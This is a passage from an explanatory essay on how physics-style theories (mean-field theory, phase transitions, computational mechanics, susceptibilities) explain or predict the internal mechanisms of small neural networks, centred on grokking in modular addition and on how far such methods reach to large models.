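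Later work has revised some details. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) cites a finding that neurons in the first layer follow simpler waves than Nanda and colleagues thought. Other training settings seemed to produce different circuits, including one that researchers nicknamed the "pizza" to distinguish it from the original "clock". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the variants. An informal write-up of the original work, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, says that some details of even this small model remained unclear.

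### Grokking

These networks soon get every training sum right but fail on new ones, as if they had memorised the answers. Much later, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, they suddenly get nearly all the new sums right too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Because Nanda and colleagues knew which waves the finished network used, they could look for those waves earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only the five key frequencies, and how badly it did without them. Training fell into three phases:

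- **Memorisation**, up to about pass 1,400. The network learned the training sums without using the waves.
- **Circuit formation**, up to about pass 9,400. It gradually came to rely on the waves, but its loss on new sums hardly moved.
- **Cleanup**, up to about pass 14,000. The memorised answers faded, and the loss on new sums suddenly fell.

Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, causes the cleanup. It favours the waves because they solve the task with smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never went from memorising to solving new sums. With enough training data, the losses on old and new sums fell together.

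So the network changes gradually inside, even though its performance jumps. Nobody could have found this explanation from a curve of loss against time. But Nanda and colleagues admit that they could not predict when the jump would come. Physicists are good at predicting where a system switches from one behaviour to another.

### Each neuron and its background

The physicists used mean-field theory, the method used to calculate the capacity of Hopfield's memory. *Mean field sequence*, an introduction for interpretability researchers by Dmitry and Lauren, compares it to supply and demand. Each shopper takes the price of bread as given, since one person's purchases hardly affect it, but the price depends on what all the buyers and sellers do. At equilibrium, the choices they make in response to the price together produce that same price.

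In a wide network with one hidden layer, the neurons play the part of the shoppers:

1. Take the error that the whole network still makes as a fixed background. Removing one neuron out of thousands barely changes it.
2. Work out how likely each setting of a single neuron's weights is, given that background.
3. Add up the contributions of many neurons drawn from this distribution, which gives the network's output and hence its error.
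4. Require this error to equal the one assumed at the start.

The last step is the self-consistency condition. Its solution describes the distribution of the neurons' weights, so it contains information about the parts as well as the total.

Dmitry and Lauren tested the idea on a network whose hidden neurons had two incoming weights each, so they could plot each neuron as a point. After ordinary training, the points formed a clover leaf. They then trained 2,048 new neurons separately, each responding only to the finished network's background. The new neurons formed the same clover leaf, and a network made of them had a very similar loss. When they used the background of a lazier network instead, the new neurons didn't match it. In this small case at least, the background was enough to determine what the neurons did.

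### A phase transition among the neurons

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, applied mean-field theory to modular addition. They simplified the problem considerably:

- The network has one hidden layer, and each neuron squares its total input.
- Training includes random noise and continues until the weights reach a statistical equilibrium.
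- The network trains on every possible sum, with none held back.
- Both P and the number of neurons are very large.
- Besides ordinary weight decay, there is an extra penalty on large weights, chosen so that different frequencies don't affect each other.

Each neuron has one weight for every possible first number and another for every possible second number. Rubin and colleagues used the symmetry of the task to find the likely patterns in these weights. Adding 1 to the first number always adds 1 to the answer, so no hour on the clock is special. Waves are the natural patterns for such a problem because moving a wave round the clock changes only its phase. Multiplying all the numbers by a constant also preserves the rules of addition but turns one frequency into another. On the seven-hour clock, multiplying by 3 turns frequency 1 into frequency 3. When P is prime, every frequency can turn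 into every other, so they are all equivalent.

This symmetry simplifies the background enormously. The network's average error always has the same pattern as the correct answers, and only its size e can change, from 1 when the network has learned nothing towards 0. Let Φ be the squared strength of one wave in a neuron's weights, taken to be the same for both inputs. The probability of that strength is proportional to exp(−P·s), where

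s = Φ − u·e²·Φ² + γΦ³/3

The first term is the penalty from weight decay. The second is the benefit of reducing the error. The parameter u is proportional to 1/σ⁴, where σ² is the amount of noise in training. The last term comes from the extra penalty, whose strength is γ.

Suppose γ = 3, and write g for u·e². Then s = Φ − gΦ² + Φ³. When g = 1.9, the lowest point is at Φ = 0, where the neuron has no wave. There is a second valley near Φ = 0.9, but its floor is about 0.09 higher. With P = 401, this makes it roughly e³⁶ times less likely, so practically no neuron is there. When g = 2, the formula becomes

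s = Φ(1 − Φ)²

which is zero both at Φ = 0 and at Φ = 1. Neurons can now have either no wave or a full-sized one, but hardly anything in between. Physicists call such a jump a first-order phase transition. Boiling is another example.

The self-consistency condition then limits how many neurons develop waves. As some do, the error e shrinks, which lowers g and makes waves less favourable for the rest. Over a range of noise levels, the network therefore contains neurons with waves and neurons without them, as a closed container can hold both water droplets and vapour. Solving the equations numerically for P = 401, Rubin and colleagues found that this mixed phase begins when the noise σ² falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over that range the error falls by about 30 per cent.

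We can get most of Nanda and colleagues' algorithm from here with school trigonometry. Suppose a neuron's weights follow a wave with phase φ for the first number, a, and phase ψ for the second, b. When the neuron squares the sum of the two, the result contains

2cos(ωa + φ)·cos(ωb + ψ) = cos(ω(a + b) + φ + ψ) + cos(ω(a − b) + φ − ψ)

The first term on the right is a wave in a + b. If the neuron's output weight for each answer c is cos(ωc + φ + ψ), then adding up neurons with many different phases cancels everything except cos ω(a + b − c). Rubin and colleagues averaged over the output weights, so their theory provides the waves needed for this last step but doesn't show the step itself.

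### How well the theory matches experiments

The evidence for modular addition itself is limited. Rubin and colleagues solved their equations for this task but didn't train new networks on it. They compared the waves they derived with those Andrey Gromov had already reported in networks of the same design, and the two agreed. They didn't check the predicted noise levels for the transition against trained networks.

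The paper's main experiments use another task, learning a function with a large linear part and a small cubic part. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes. As they scaled the networks up, a sharp transition developed near σ² = 0.18, where the networks began to learn the cubic part. The distribution of the neurons' weights agreed well with the theory, especially before the transition. The networks learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas a lazy network, whose features hardly change, would need about 500,000.

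The theory of modular addition also does not describe grokking as Nanda and colleagues saw it. Their networks jumped after a certain amount of training, while the theory predicts a jump at a certain amount of noise. The theoretical network trains on every sum, so there are no unseen sums to test it on. Rubin and colleagues say that this simplification hides the gap between training and test performance. They did see a delayed fall in test loss when they trained narrow networks on a small set of examples, but this was again on the cubic task.

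Dmitry and Lauren therefore claim too much when they describe the explanation of modular addition as "experimentally verified to extremely high precision" and say it predicts the fraction of the data at which the network generalises.

### Whether the mechanism comes for free

Dmitry and Lauren argue that if nobody had reverse engineered the network, a mean-field analysis of a related network would have given us the mechanism "for free".

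Rubin and colleagues derived the waves from the task, the network and the training rule, without using measurements of a trained network's weights. The result is a statistical description of parts, and the algorithm nearly follows from that description. This refutes the second premise as a general claim about statistical physics.

The physicists had help in recovering the mechanism. Nanda's and Gromov's papers came out in January 2023 and the theory in October, so they knew what they were looking for. They took the squaring neurons from Gromov, which make the trigonometry easy, and chose the extra penalty to make the frequencies separate. Someone who didn't know the answer might have made other choices and got stuck. The task is also unusually easy to analyze, because its symmetry makes waves an almost inevitable part of the solution. Photographs of rabbits and turtles, by contrast, have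 no exact symmetry that turns every photograph into every other.

The theory also leaves out facts about particular networks. It treats all frequencies alike, so it can't predict that one transformer used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and we have to inspect the network to find out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports that simple networks without attention used essentially all the available frequencies, while one-layer transformers used far fewer, so treating all frequencies alike suits the simple networks better. Because the special penalty keeps the frequencies separate, the simplified theory also allows one neuron to have many of them, whereas most neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network had one.

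Later theories of training fill part of this gap. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the features to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which frequencies compete within each neuron and the random starting weights favour one of them. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that such work assumes waves are the right patterns to study, and they try to derive the waves from the data instead. For each value of the first number, they tabulate how often each second number occurs with each answer. With a complete set of sums, each table shifts the clock by a fixed number of hours, and waves are the patterns that all these shifts preserve, apart from a change of phase.

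Their equations also show how the competition works. Take a neuron in which one wave has the same small strength r in the weights for both inputs and for the output, with matching phases. Then

dr/dt = Cr² − λr

where C depends on the data and λ is the weight decay. A wave grows only if r is greater than λ/C. If we ignore weight decay, it grows explosively at time 1/(Cr₀), where r₀ is its starting strength. A wave that starts twice as strong as its rival therefore takes off in half the time, when the rival has only doubled. (The equation holds only while the weights are small, so it describes how the winner emerges but not what happens afterwards.)

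Wang and colleagues then varied the weight decay in networks for which 10 per cent of the training answers were random. With no weight decay, the network memorised all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and failed on new sums. At 0.0001 it still memorised the wrong answers but got new sums right. At 0.0005 it got new sums right and ignored the wrong answers, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. On Woodward's account this is good evidence, because they changed one quantity and saw the network switch from one solution to another. They also applied the method to another operation, XOR, and observed the frequency they had predicted.

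This theory also came after the reverse engineering. But it explains why training produces waves when memorising would fit the training sums just as well, which researchers can't learn by taking a finished network apart.

### Attention to position or to meaning

Other theories have predicted which of several mechanisms a network will learn. An attention layer moves information between the tokens of a text, and it can select the source tokens by their position or by their meaning. To find what "it" refers to, for example, a layer could always take information from three words back, or it could take information from a noun with a suitable meaning.

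*A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) presents a single attention layer simple enough to analyse mathematically. The layer learns from a target that mixes attention by position with attention by meaning. With few examples, the layer that fits the data best attends by position. Above a threshold number of examples, the best-fitting layer attends by meaning, and its error on new examples drops noticeably. The threshold is higher when the role of meaning is harder to detect in the target.

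The theory therefore uses the amount of data to predict a change of mechanism, which can be detected from the test error without examining the model's internals. As in the student-teacher setup, though, the theorists built both mechanisms into the problem, so the theory only had to predict which of the two would occur.

### A fractal inside a transformer

Computational mechanics, a theory with roots in physics, describes what an observer must remember about the past of a process to predict its future as well as possible. Suppose a hidden machine has three states and emits a token at each step. The observer can't see the state but can keep track of how probable each one is. Token A has an 80 per cent chance of appearing in the first state and a 10 per cent chance in each of the others. If all three states are equally likely at first, seeing an A changes their probabilities to 80, 10 and 10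 per cent. The machine may then change state, and the next token changes the probabilities again.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. The point jumps as each token arrives. For some machines, the points it can reach form a fractal, a shape that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself. Anyone who knows the machine can calculate this shape without training a network.

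In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), researchers trained a transformer on the output of such a machine. They then searched its internal activity for a plane in which the activity matched the observer's probabilities. They found one, and the pattern in it closely resembled the predicted fractal. The match was better when the transformer's loss was lower.

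This is impressive because the prediction was specific and concerned the inside of a network. But it covers only what the network represents. A mechanist would also want to know how the attention layers update the point when a new token arrives, and whether later layers use it. Altering the point and checking whether the predictions change accordingly would help, as it did with the board inside OthelloGPT. The theory is also harder to apply to ordinary text, because nobody knows what hidden machine, if any, produces that text.

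### Susceptibilities

A magnet's susceptibility measures how much its magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field. Physicists can work it out without applying a field, by measuring how much the magnetisation fluctuates. At a given temperature, a magnet whose magnetisation fluctuates more also responds more to a field.

*Structural Inference* (2025) carries this idea over to language models. The counterpart of the field is a small change in the training data, such as slightly more computer code, and the question is how each part of the network would respond. Retraining the network for every such change would be slow. Instead, the researchers sample many sets of weights close to the trained ones. For each sample they record how far the overall loss L has moved from its trained value L*, and how the loss ℓ on one particular token compares with L. The token's susceptibility is

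χ = −Cov(L − L*, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If disturbing the weights hurts the model's predictions in general but hurts this token less, χ is positive. If it hurts this token more, χ is negative.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied the same approach to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, and computed a list of susceptibilities for each of 780,000 tokens in context. Tokens with similar lists formed clusters, many of which made sense to a human reader. One cluster contained words that start sentences, another contained the ends of sentences, and others contained mathematical notation or code-like syntax. The researchers conclude that the model has learned to respond to hundreds of patterns, and report that this structure persists in models of different sizes.

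The name "spectroscopy" fits because, as with the sun's spectrum, researchers need a key to interpret the measurements. Here they find it by reading the tokens in each cluster. The method needs no teacher, symmetry or hidden machine, so researchers can apply it to real text, but it reveals less than methods that rely on them. It can show that a network treats the ends of sentences as a group, but not how the network recognises the end of a sentence. In the trained resistor networks, researchers could identify walls and corridors from the susceptible resistors because they could follow the current between them.

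### How far these methods reach

In the clearest successes, the theorists knew the structure of the task in advance, whether it was the symmetry of addition, a target made of two kinds of attention, or a hidden machine with three states. They also chose variables that describe parts of the network, such as the strength of a wave in a neuron's weights, just as the overlaps between student and teacher neurons do.

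None of these theories has recovered the mechanism of a large model. The addition networks and the attention model have only one or two layers. Pythia-14M is a real language model, but GPT-3 is 12,500 times its size. The susceptibilities also revealed patterns in Pythia-14M, not algorithms.

Dmitry and Lauren say that mean-field theory can handle many layers in principle, but they expect it to be less useful for behaviour that depends strongly on depth. Crowded features are also an obstacle, because large models seem to represent many more features than they have neurons. A reader of *Mean field sequence* asked whether the method needs a large surplus of neurons. The reply was that it needs fewer than one might fear, since the error on a typical input shrinks roughly as 1/√N with N neurons. But the usual theory needs heavy modification for narrow networks with crowded features.

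Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, point out that exact theories of feature learning are cumbersome and mostly limited to shallow networks. They instead estimate only how the amount of data a network needs grows with its width and the size of its input. They start from the probability that a random network resembles the target. If this is e^(−1,000), the network needs a number of examples roughly proportional to 1,000. They then compare several ways in which neurons could make the resemblance more likely. For instance, all the neurons might align slightly with a useful feature, or a few might specialise in it. They predict that the network will learn whichever of these arrangements is most probable.

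Such predictions were checked on two- and three-layer networks, convolutional networks and single attention heads. The method extends the theory to more kinds of network, but someone still has to supply the list of options, which for modular addition would have to include waves.

Large models are also hard to reverse engineer. Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual work to understand a one-layer transformer that performs a single task, and they say larger models will require automated methods.
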